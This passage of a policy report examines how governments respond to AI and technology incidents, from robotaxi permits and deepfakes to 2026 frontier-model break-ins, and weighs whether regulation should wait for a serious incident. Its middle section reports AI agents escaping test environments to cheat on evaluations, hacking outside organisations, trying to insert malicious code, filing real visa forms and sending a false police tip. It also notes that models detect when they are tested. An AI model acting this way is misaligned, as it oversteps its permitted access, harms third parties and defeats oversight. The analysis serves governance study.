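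Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. They argue that governments could respond to Uber's fatal crash because a few identifiable companies run such fleets under permits, so regulators could reach them. Deepfake software had spread to anonymous users before any authority could recall it. They also found that their measure of deepfake risk fell after TikTok adopted a policy in August 2020, but not after broad government frameworks between 2022 and 2024.

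That plausibly explains why deepfakes are hard to control, but it overstates the role of permits in Arizona. It also doesn't explain the Autopilot case, where NHTSA took years even though Tesla was easy to identify and contact and could update every car remotely.

Measures that officials can impose quickly are also easy to lift. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 2026) reports that China's industry-wide safety review ended in late June and that some cities then began issuing permits again. California's orders against Cruise and Waymo had no end date and required each company to fix the problem before officials would lift them. How long a measure lasts therefore depends more on the conditions for lifting it than on how quickly officials imposed it.

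### Candour

Cruise lost its driverless permits after the DMV concluded that it had withheld information. Waymo was more open and still faced an order. In June it filed a recall with NHTSA, which described its cars entering closed construction zones more than a dozen times, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also explained the fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could fail to recognise a construction zone, or could enter one at speed because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

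Waymo's record has flaws. Its safety committee began reviewing six similar events on 20 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, about a month before the company paused freeway rides and two months before it filed the recall. The investigation may have reasonably taken that long, but passengers were still riding on freeways for about a month after it began.

A company's candour seems to explain the breadth of a regulator's order better than it explains whether the regulator issues one. Cruise lost all driverless operation in California, while Waymo lost only freeway driving. Even this narrower claim rests on two cases, and Cruise's car had also seriously injured someone, which may explain the broader order.

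Candour might show no clear pattern across cases because concealment delays a response while it works but provokes a harsher one when it fails. Tesla's redacted crash reports kept attention low, while the discovery that Milwaukee's police had used facial recognition without telling their oversight commission helped to end its use there. Comparing open organisations with secretive ones could therefore show no difference, even if secrecy mattered a great deal in individual cases.

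### Who would lose the product

Governments acted fastest when few people would miss the product. Few people relied on Uber's test cars, while millions used Autopilot or Facebook. Officials may hesitate to take a product away from that many voters.

Australia's social media age limit is a counterexample to the idea that having many users protects a technology from strong responses, since about a million children aged 10 to 15 had accounts. One could reply that children can't vote and that adults kept their accounts. That may well be right, but it changes the explanation from "many users" to "many users who vote and would object" after the result is known. The new explanation would be more convincing if someone used it to predict correctly which country acts next.

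The table can't show whether a fast response is better explained by officials' power to stop a product or by its small user base. Seven of the nine cases have an identifiable incident from which to measure response time. In five of those seven, officials could order people to stop using the product, and few members of the public would have lost it. Neither was true in the other two. Officials acted within about a month in four of the five cases and in neither of the two.

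The pattern is also weaker than it looks. If speed had nothing to do with either feature, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that all four fast responses fell among those five cases. And if the response time in the Waymo case is measured from April instead of November, only three of the five responses count as fast.

The two features also tend to go together, because a product that needs no permit can reach millions of people before its faults are known, and by then many users would object to losing it.

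### Strong responses without a local failure

San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition without a known local wrongful arrest, so neither harm nor candour can explain its decision. The city had power over its own departments, but so did hundreds of other cities that did nothing. Unlike most of them, San Francisco had a drafted ordinance supported by 25 groups. Australia likewise had an organised campaign and a state proposal that the national government could adopt.

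A ready proposal isn't enough either. The Kids Online Safety Act had overwhelming support in the US Senate and still expired. Preparation seems to matter most when one body can adopt the proposal alone, as a city council can, and less when a regulator already has an order it can issue.

### Studies of many incidents

Larger samples should help, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that analysis across many AI incidents is still at an early stage. Most of this analysis relies on the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from news reports.

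In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the database. They sorted the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. They then read the material on 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

Incidents with an identifiable responsible party were not more likely to get a response. The same known organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents in the database, but in only 33% of those with responses. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. Roughly 4% of incidents with a single known organisation had a response (16 of 430), compared with 16% of those where both parties were unknown (14 of 90).

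About 80% of the incidents with unknown parties involved deepfakes. After students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated fake nude images of classmates, parents organised, the police investigated and legislators proposed new laws. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded legislation partly because the victims had nobody to hold responsible.

These numbers have limited bearing on freezes and bans. Editors were supposed to tag official statements from developers and deployers, but only five of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims, campaigners and politicians. The study therefore compares how much public reaction the database captured, not how strongly governments acted. Tagging began in 2023, just as deepfake incidents surged, which may have inflated their share. Chance alone would also produce a gap at least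 as large as the one between 45% and 33% about 7% of the time.

In seven of the study's incidents with responses, a company had harmed users of a system it had built and deployed itself. Authorities held the company to account in three of them, including under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the companies mostly offered statements or temporary changes. Many of the companies in these seven incidents had huge numbers of users, so this is modest evidence that existing legal powers matter even when a product is popular.

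Two studies of the same database report very different figures for responses, largely because they count different things. Richards and colleagues had responses for only 5% of their incidents. A later study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that 57.5% involved a recall, suspension or removal, which would suggest that strong responses are common. But it searched for words such as "recall" and "shutdown", which can't reliably distinguish a government order from a company's own decision, or a weekend's pause from a permanent withdrawal.

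They also report that 87.5% of incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rules, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. But they used the method of detection as one sign of compliance, so their definition of compliance itself creates much of that gap. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents themselves.

### Lupo on incidents and regulation

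In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, Lupo (2023) asks whether incidents lead to regulation at all. Lupo reviews the literature on older technologies and analyzes 108 AI ethics documents, three incident databases and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

The historical examples make the link between incidents and better rules look strong. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department to an independent safety agency. In 2008 the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced a programme to improve pilots' and air traffic controllers' English, drawing on seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that had killed 1,460 people. That reform came 32 years after the earliest accident, so incidents can produce better rules even when the response is very slow.

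The link is much weaker for AI. Only three of the 108 ethics documents mentioned investigating incidents, and none set up a system for doing so. The draft AI Act did not follow the incident counts closely either. Police accounted for about 40% of government incidents in one database and the justice system for under 6%, but the draft put several court uses on its high-risk list. The list omitted self-driving cars, which were among the technologies most often involved in incidents, though the EU already had separate vehicle laws.

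Lupo concludes that the analysis confirms a link between incidents and regulation, but concedes that it can't establish how far incidents in government influenced the Commission. A list of risks could match a list of incidents because legislators learned from the incidents, or because both lists reflect the same public worries. The historical examples all ended in regulation, so they can't show how often incidents don't lead to regulation.

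### Missing incidents

The same problem affects the nine cases in the table, which people remember because either the harm or the response was striking. Suppose officials with the power to stop a product use it after 10 of 200 incidents. A list of famous cases would include several of those 10 and few of the other 190, because a minor fault soon disappears from the news if officials don't act on it. Judging from the list, officials would seem to use the power nearly every time, when they actually used it after 5% of incidents.

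News coverage leaves out many self-driving collisions in California. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies must file with the DMV. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, and none in more than half of the months, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for reporting delays did not strengthen the correlation much.

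The comparison makes the database look a little less complete than it is, because the DMV's records include minor bumps that few people would call AI failures. But it shows that collisions usually led to no order, even in a state that could suspend a permit immediately. Other fields lack even this kind of check, and failures that nobody noticed do not appear in any database.

The cases aren't independent either. Four involve self-driving cars, the same California department handled two of them, and later regulators could learn from earlier failures. With nine cases and seven possible explanations in the table, it's easy to find a combination that fits every outcome. Judgements such as "clear cause" are especially risky when the person making them already knows how the government responded.

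### Ranking the explanations

With those limits, the explanations rank as follows:

1. The power to stop use before proving a defect survives best, as an explanation of speed. It has no counterexample among the fast orders, and the study by Richards and colleagues gives it some outside support. Driver assistance in Europe could provide a better test, because it is a mass-market product that needs approval. If European regulators also take years to act on repeated crashes, this explanation would lose much of its appeal.
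2. The number of voters who would lose the product comes a close second. It fits nearly the same cases but needs an adjustment for Australia. Evidence that officials considered a ban and dropped it for fear of owners' anger would strengthen it.
3. A drafted proposal with organised support best explains the actions of city councils and parliaments, but adds little for regulators that can already issue orders.
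4. Candour may explain how broad an order is, on the evidence of very few cases.
5. A clear cause, measured exposure, severity and the number of incidents do worst. They are good reasons for a response to be strong or weak, but in these cases they rarely predicted which it would be.

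## How have governments responded to frontier AI incidents so far?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Governments have sometimes acted quickly against a single AI product. They have done much less about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, although several agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. By early December, no government appears to have ordered a company to stop training, testing or selling a model because of those break-ins.

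### Italy blocks ChatGPT for four weeks

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante cited the leak, but it also objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, gave out false information about real people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

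On 11 April the Garante said it would lift the order if, by the end of the month, OpenAI explained its use of data, let people object to the use of their data for training, corrected or erased false statements about them, and asked users to confirm their age. OpenAI had until September to add a proper age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

Like California's DMV, the Garante could stop a service before examining it, and it acted about as fast. The block fits less well with the idea that officials spare popular products, because ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users worldwide. But it was only four months old, so few Italians can have depended on it yet.

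The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get around such blocks. In a later study of more than 36,000 programmers, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The block seems to have done little harm, probably because it was short and easy to evade.

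The Garante's block also got results, since people gained a way to object to the use of their data within a month. But the Garante might have got the same results by setting the same terms and deadline and keeping the block in reserve. OpenAI had already fixed the bug behind the leak, and the other problems were long-standing faults rather than emergencies. The order was probably slightly harsher than necessary. In December 2024, the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI appealed.

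### Europe bans nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned nudification apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The main scandal behind it involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. From late December 2025, users used Grok to undress women and children in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within a few weeks, after X promised better safeguards. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, according to the OECD's *EU Investigates X's AI Grok for Generating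 Non-Consensual Sexual Images* (2026).

The ban came quickly because a suitable bill was already under way. In November 2025, before the Grok scandal, the Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and delay parts of it. Legislators added the ban to this bill, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In Kingdon's terms, the scandal supplied the problem and the political will, and the Omnibus meant campaigners did not have to wait years for a new law.

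The EU went from scandal to ban in less than a year, which is fast for the EU, but the problem was not new. An app called DeepNude offered the same service in 2019, and in 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo circulated fake nudes of more than 20 girls. Nudification apps have almost no legitimate use, so a ban has very little downside, and legislators did not need precise evidence of how much harm the apps did. The EU could have acted years earlier, so its response looks late rather than hasty.

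The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Legislators tightened the rules on a highly visible harm while giving companies more time to address less visible ones.

### AI agents break into outside systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the models were trying to cheat on a test of their abilities.

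The announcement led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 sessions in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, in which Claude had broken into three outside organisations. Meta then disclosed that its agents had also hacked companies. In both Anthropic's and Meta's tests, the agents had internet access by mistake.

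On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during another security test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat.

Anthropic's review is a rare example of an AI company publishing the number of sessions as well as the number of incidents. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 sessions, or about one per 47,000, although with so few incidents the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 228,000. At one in 47,000, a company that ran a million such sessions would expect about 21 incidents. The review covered only security tests, and Anthropic later found problems in other kinds of tests.

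In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed an inbox for the general public. They also describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

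Anthropic disclosed two more cases in October. In May and August, one of its models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. In July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

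No injuries from these incidents have come to light, and Fischer and Presta write that most of the hacks exposed no personal data. The delays in noticing the incidents are more worrying. OpenAI seems to have taken about two months to discover the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about as long to notice the false tip. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. An order to report incidents immediately would not have shortened these delays, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

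### Which responses were binding?

| Date in 2026 | Response | Could anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Anthropic pauses training | No, it was the company's own decision |
| After the July announcement | OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | No, it was the company's own decision |
| 10 August | Members of Congress send Anthropic questions | No, a letter cannot compel answers |
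| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | No, it is voluntary |
| 9 October | A White House task force demands immediate disclosure | Unclear |
| By mid-October | The EU requests information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, with fines |
| By November | Australia plans tougher rules | Not yet |

Only the EU clearly used a legal power. Since 2 August, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The office can evaluate models, restrict access to them in Europe and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

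European Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic in July, and both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Companies can be fined for ignoring such a request or giving misleading answers, but the requests do not restrict what they build or test. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requesting information as the first of three powers designed to escalate.

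The AI Office may also lack the authority to go much further. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers say the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act's duties to manage serious risks apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. The Commission could reply that a second model took part and that OpenAI described only one of the two as unreleased.

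The exemption has a sensible purpose, since companies might avoid looking for dangerous behaviour if every bad test result counted as a violation. That reasoning is much weaker when a test harms an outside company that never agreed to take part.

The United States relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The one-page document calls for four layers of checks, including external reviews and independent board-level supervision (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

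President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The companies accepted outside audits in principle, but the accord sets no penalty for companies that break their commitments.

The administration took a firmer line after it learned of the visa applications. On 9 October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the demand to incidents involving government systems. Three days earlier, Rao (2026) had written in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that the White House showed little interest in regulation.

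Twenty unprocessed forms did less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but they reached the government's own website. The government's response may therefore have depended more on who was affected than on how much damage was done. The order of events can't prove this, because the task force did not exist in July and incidents had been accumulating.

The demand's legal force is doubtful because, according to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-outs. In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies that want government contracts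 or goodwill still have reason to comply, but a company with something embarrassing to hide would have less to fear than under a law with fines.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. In November, Information Age reported that the government was planning tougher rules (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

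The companies went further than any government. OpenAI quarantined the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to a second letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. OpenAI also let METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigate. Anthropic paused training and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Like the robotaxi companies' voluntary halts, these steps can be broad and fast, but the company decides when it has done enough. Waymo decided it had done enough in July, and its cars drove into construction zones again in November.

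A government order to halt all such testing would have been hard to justify, because the known harm was small and a halt would have stopped the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. But by early August officials knew that agents at several companies had broken into real organisations, in some cases because of basic mistakes such as leaving the agents connected to the internet. A binding rule to isolate risky tests and monitor their network traffic would have placed little burden on companies. The United States had enough evidence for such a rule, so it underreacted by settling for a voluntary accord. The EU acted within about ten weeks of getting its powers, a reasonable pace for a new office that first asked for documents informally.

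### Hype, or governments left behind?

On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Klonick argued that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. AI companies can gain from alarming stories, because a model that breaks out of its test also sounds like a powerful product. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

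Scepticism was reasonable on 29 July, when the public knew of one such break-in, largely from OpenAI itself, which did not publish its full technical report until 26 August. But Anthropic disclosed its own incidents the next day and other disclosures followed, so the breach no longer looked like an isolated event that one company had exaggerated. Hype also doesn't explain the late disclosures. A company seeking publicity would not email a general inbox in Australia or wait for a reporter to call about Gemini, and it would have little reason to hold back a major training run.

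The warning about wrong fixes has held up better. People who picture an AI plotting its escape may demand a ban on the strongest models or argue about what the model wanted. Several of the incidents had more ordinary causes, such as an accidental internet connection or a practice form that failed to load. In his second letter, Casar asks whether anyone collected and reviewed network logs, a question any security team would ask. Regulators can require better isolation and monitoring without deciding whether "rogue" is the right word.

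Still, such measures deal with only part of the problem. When a practice form failed to load, the Anthropic model found the real form and submitted it, whereas an ordinary program would have stopped. If models keep getting better at finding ways to finish a task, they will find more of the gaps in any test environment, so developers also have to change how the models behave.

Others think governments can't keep up. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer who leads the AI practice at Marks & Clerk, told the International Bar Association that there is "an imbalance of power", because public institutions lack the companies' expertise and their knowledge of what happens inside the models. Her point about knowledge is well supported, since officials seem to have learned of most incidents from the companies, outside researchers or the press, apart from the British institute's disclosure. The EU's enforcement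 unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was getting 38 more.

A shortage of experts is a less convincing explanation for what happened in Washington. The Trump administration had dismantled much of the previous administration's AI policy because it saw the rules as barriers to innovation. It would probably have preferred voluntary promises even with more experts on staff.

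Public opinion doesn't explain the restraint either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. But *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) found little consensus on how to control the technology, even though the leading companies said they would welcome restrictions. Members of the British parliament proposed a single independent oversight body for AI, but mainly in response to deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data.

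Both readings can be right. Officials who can't examine a model or its records have to rely on the company's account of what the model did. That makes them more vulnerable to hype, but also to a company that plays an incident down, which was the more serious problem in Australia.

### Outages with no established link to AI

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the outages drew attention to AI (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

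Unrelated failures sometimes cluster by chance, though months of news about AI agents breaking into computers had made a common cause easy to imagine. If large outages happened at random about once a week on average, a calendar week with five or more would occur in about one year in six. The real rate may be lower, which would make the cluster more surprising, and finding no evidence of a link after a few days does not rule one out. The cluster was worth investigating, but it was a poor reason to restrict AI.

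AI may have contributed indirectly. Organisations were rushing to patch software flaws that AI had found, and a hurried patch can break something else. The US director of national intelligence blamed such a patch for the National Security Agency's outage. If that explanation also holds elsewhere, organisations need to test patches more carefully, though each extra day of testing leaves a known flaw open to attackers.

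In November 2026, officials responded by saying publicly what they did not know, and they do not appear to have ordered any restriction on AI. That was the right response to the evidence they had. After the TWA crash of 1996, by contrast, the White House approved costly security measures years before investigators knew the cause.

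## Should AI policy wait for a serious incident?

No known injuries resulted from the AI agent break-ins of 2026, and governments responded mostly with questions and voluntary commitments. They could hold back new binding rules for frontier AI until a serious incident shows what the rules should prevent. AI companies would still face ordinary laws on fraud, privacy and negligence.

### The case for waiting

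An incident shows regulators what to regulate. California could limit its 2026 order against Waymo to freeways because it knew where the cars had failed. Several of the AI break-ins happened because a test that should have been isolated had an internet connection. Anyone who wrote rules for AI agents in 2023 might easily have missed that risk and written less useful rules.

Early rules can also outlast the assumptions behind them. Laws on frontier AI often apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly the technology changed after September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety. Developers began to get much of their progress from using more computing power when a model answers a question, and they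 needed less to train a model of a given quality. A threshold fixed in 2024 would soon have been a worse guide to which models were dangerous. Legislators can amend a law, as San Francisco did seven months after its facial recognition ban, but they often don't. Section 230, which Congress wrote in response to a case about message boards, still protects social media companies 30 years later.

Strict rules are also hard to pass before anyone gets hurt. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he worries that China would gain an advantage. A weak law can be worse than none if it blocks a stronger one. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American tobacco rules. From 1966, these required only a mild warning on cigarette packs, while weak federal regulation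 overrode tougher state efforts.

### Evidence without an incident

Newsom requested the California report in the month of his veto. Bommasani and colleagues reject the idea that only past harm counts as evidence, though they don't support or oppose any particular bill. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. Officials can also use simulations, tests designed to make a system fail, and comparisons with older technologies. Researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain such projections were.

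Climate models are based on a physical understanding of how carbon dioxide traps heat, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a new AI model will do. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing AI is immature and that models can often detect when they are being tested. Dangerous behavior in a test is therefore good evidence that a precaution is needed, but safe behavior is much weaker evidence that it is unnecessary.

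Their main example of a missed opportunity is the internet. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program meant to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned for years about weak computer security. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they were much harder to remove once the internet had become a commercial network.

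The Morris worm is a reason to doubt that a serious incident will bring reform. It was sudden and widely covered in newspapers, and the person responsible was soon known. The Defense Department responded by funding an emergency response team for computer security, but there was no structural reform. How much reform would have saved is unclear. Bommasani and colleagues write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but they also put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Stricter security rules might also have slowed the spread of a very useful network.

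The internet example also supports some caution about regulating, because if early choices are hard to undo, early mistakes in legislation are too. In all three of the report's long case studies (the internet, tobacco and energy), earlier action would have helped. A fairer test would include a technology that governments regulated too soon.

The case for waiting is weakest against the measures that Bommasani and colleagues favour most, such as disclosure requirements, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, because these produce the evidence that governments would otherwise be waiting for. These measures are also easier to justify given the "evidence dilemma", a term their report borrows from an international scientific review: early precautions may prove unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, it may be too late for precautions to work.

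### What waiting costs in a simple example

Suppose AI development has a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 if nobody takes precautions. The expected loss is 50. Precautions taken now cost 10 and leave 30% of the risk, so acting now has an expected cost of 10 + 15 = 25.

Waiting works only if a smaller incident comes first and prompts a good response. The incident causes a loss of 20, and the response costs 10 and removes the danger completely. If a share *s* of would-be catastrophes is averted this way, the expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × [30*s* + 1,000(1 − *s*)], or 50 − 48.5*s*.

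| Policy | Expected cost if *s* is 60% | Expected cost if *s* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 25 | 25 |
| Wait for a smaller incident | 20.9 | 30.6 |
| Act now and also respond to a smaller incident | 16.3 | 19.2 |

Waiting is the cheaper of the first two policies if *s* is above about 52%. This condition is hard to meet because *s* is the chance that a smaller incident comes first, multiplied by the chance that governments then respond correctly and in time. If a smaller incident comes first in 80% of cases and governments get the response right in 75% of those, *s* is 60%. If they get it right in only half of those, *s* is 40%.

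The last row shows that governments can take precautions while they wait. If precautions don't change how often a smaller incident comes before a catastrophe, waiting alone is the cheapest policy only when *s* is above about 74%.

The example favors waiting by assuming a perfect response. If the response removed only 70% of the danger, as early precautions do, *s* would have to be about 75% for waiting to beat acting now. The example also leaves out misleading incidents. Even if AI development is safe, a frightening event may prompt a response that costs 10. If that happens in 60% of the safe cases, it adds 5.7 to the cost of waiting, bringing it to 26.6 even with *s* at 60%.

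The example also leaves out some reasons to wait. Researchers may find cheaper precautions in the meantime, and early rules may delay useful medicines or stay in force after they stop making sense. The 5% chance of catastrophe is also invented. With *s* at 60%, acting now has a lower expected loss than waiting only if that chance is above about 8.5%, and with *s* at 40%, only if it is above about 3%. People who disagree about the chance can disagree about waiting even if they have the same opinion of governments. Finally, the example counts only the size of a catastrophe's losses, not whether a society could recover from them.

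Governments could at least try to replace the invented figures. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers can check their terrorism models against past attacks, but they would have little to check a model of AI risk against. The estimates would still be useful, because other people could see and dispute the assumptions.

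### Would anyone recognise a warning shot?

A warning shot is an AI incident, short of a catastrophe, that makes larger future risks credible to decision-makers. Because this definition depends on how people react, nobody can be sure in advance that an incident will count as one.

The most pessimistic view is that the most dangerous AI systems will give no warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people a chance to stop it. It also argues that a smaller disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI, for example, AI companies might say that they had to hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

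That view may overestimate how evenly AI abilities develop. Current models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might try something harmful before it is able to succeed. The agents in the 2026 break-ins did things their developers had not intended, and people eventually noticed. Some warnings are therefore more likely, but a far more capable system might not fail where people could see it.

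Campaigners for a pause in AI development worry instead that people will misread the warning. If an AI running intensive care machines in many hospitals caused thousands of deaths, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators connected the deaths, much of the public might have accepted another explanation or lost interest. On this view, people would see the deaths as a warning about AI only if someone had already explained why an AI might cause them. A mistaken first explanation can also prompt a response to the wrong danger, as it did after the TWA crash.

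In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht expects similar confusion after a cyberattack. Officials would see failed power grids and ransom demands long before they learned how much the attackers had relied on AI. They would probably tighten network security and leave AI models alone. That could still prevent the next attack, but it would do little about other dangers from the same models. Leicht also warns that companies' safeguards may stop amateurs so well that the first successful misuse comes from a determined, well-funded group and does a great deal of damage.

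An incident may also draw attention to a side issue. Leicht compares this to France in the 1930s, which responded to the growing threat from Germany by finishing the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications. German tanks went around it in 1940. In AI, a deepfake that causes a stock market panic could lead legislators to adopt firm positions and pass laws that have little to do with the most dangerous models. The EU's 2026 ban on nudification apps is a mild example.

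Leicht's claim that near misses attract little political attention also looks too strong, since China and California both restricted robotaxis after incidents with no reported injuries. Governments have also reacted to what an AI model could do before any disaster had occurred. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of weaknesses in critical software, drew the attention of governments around the world. Trump then signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI.

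Leicht also suspects that only the first shock has its full effect, because positions harden afterwards. With Waymo, however, California acted only after the second group of construction-zone incidents.

Some harms never produce a shock. Leicht expects AI to reduce hiring gradually, without a single event that makes headlines. At the panel Bracy covered, Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute said that evidence about social media came from whistleblowers and internal studies. He added that harm from chatbots may be harder to spot because the conversations are private. A government that waits for an incident might never act on problems like these.

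### What preparation can change

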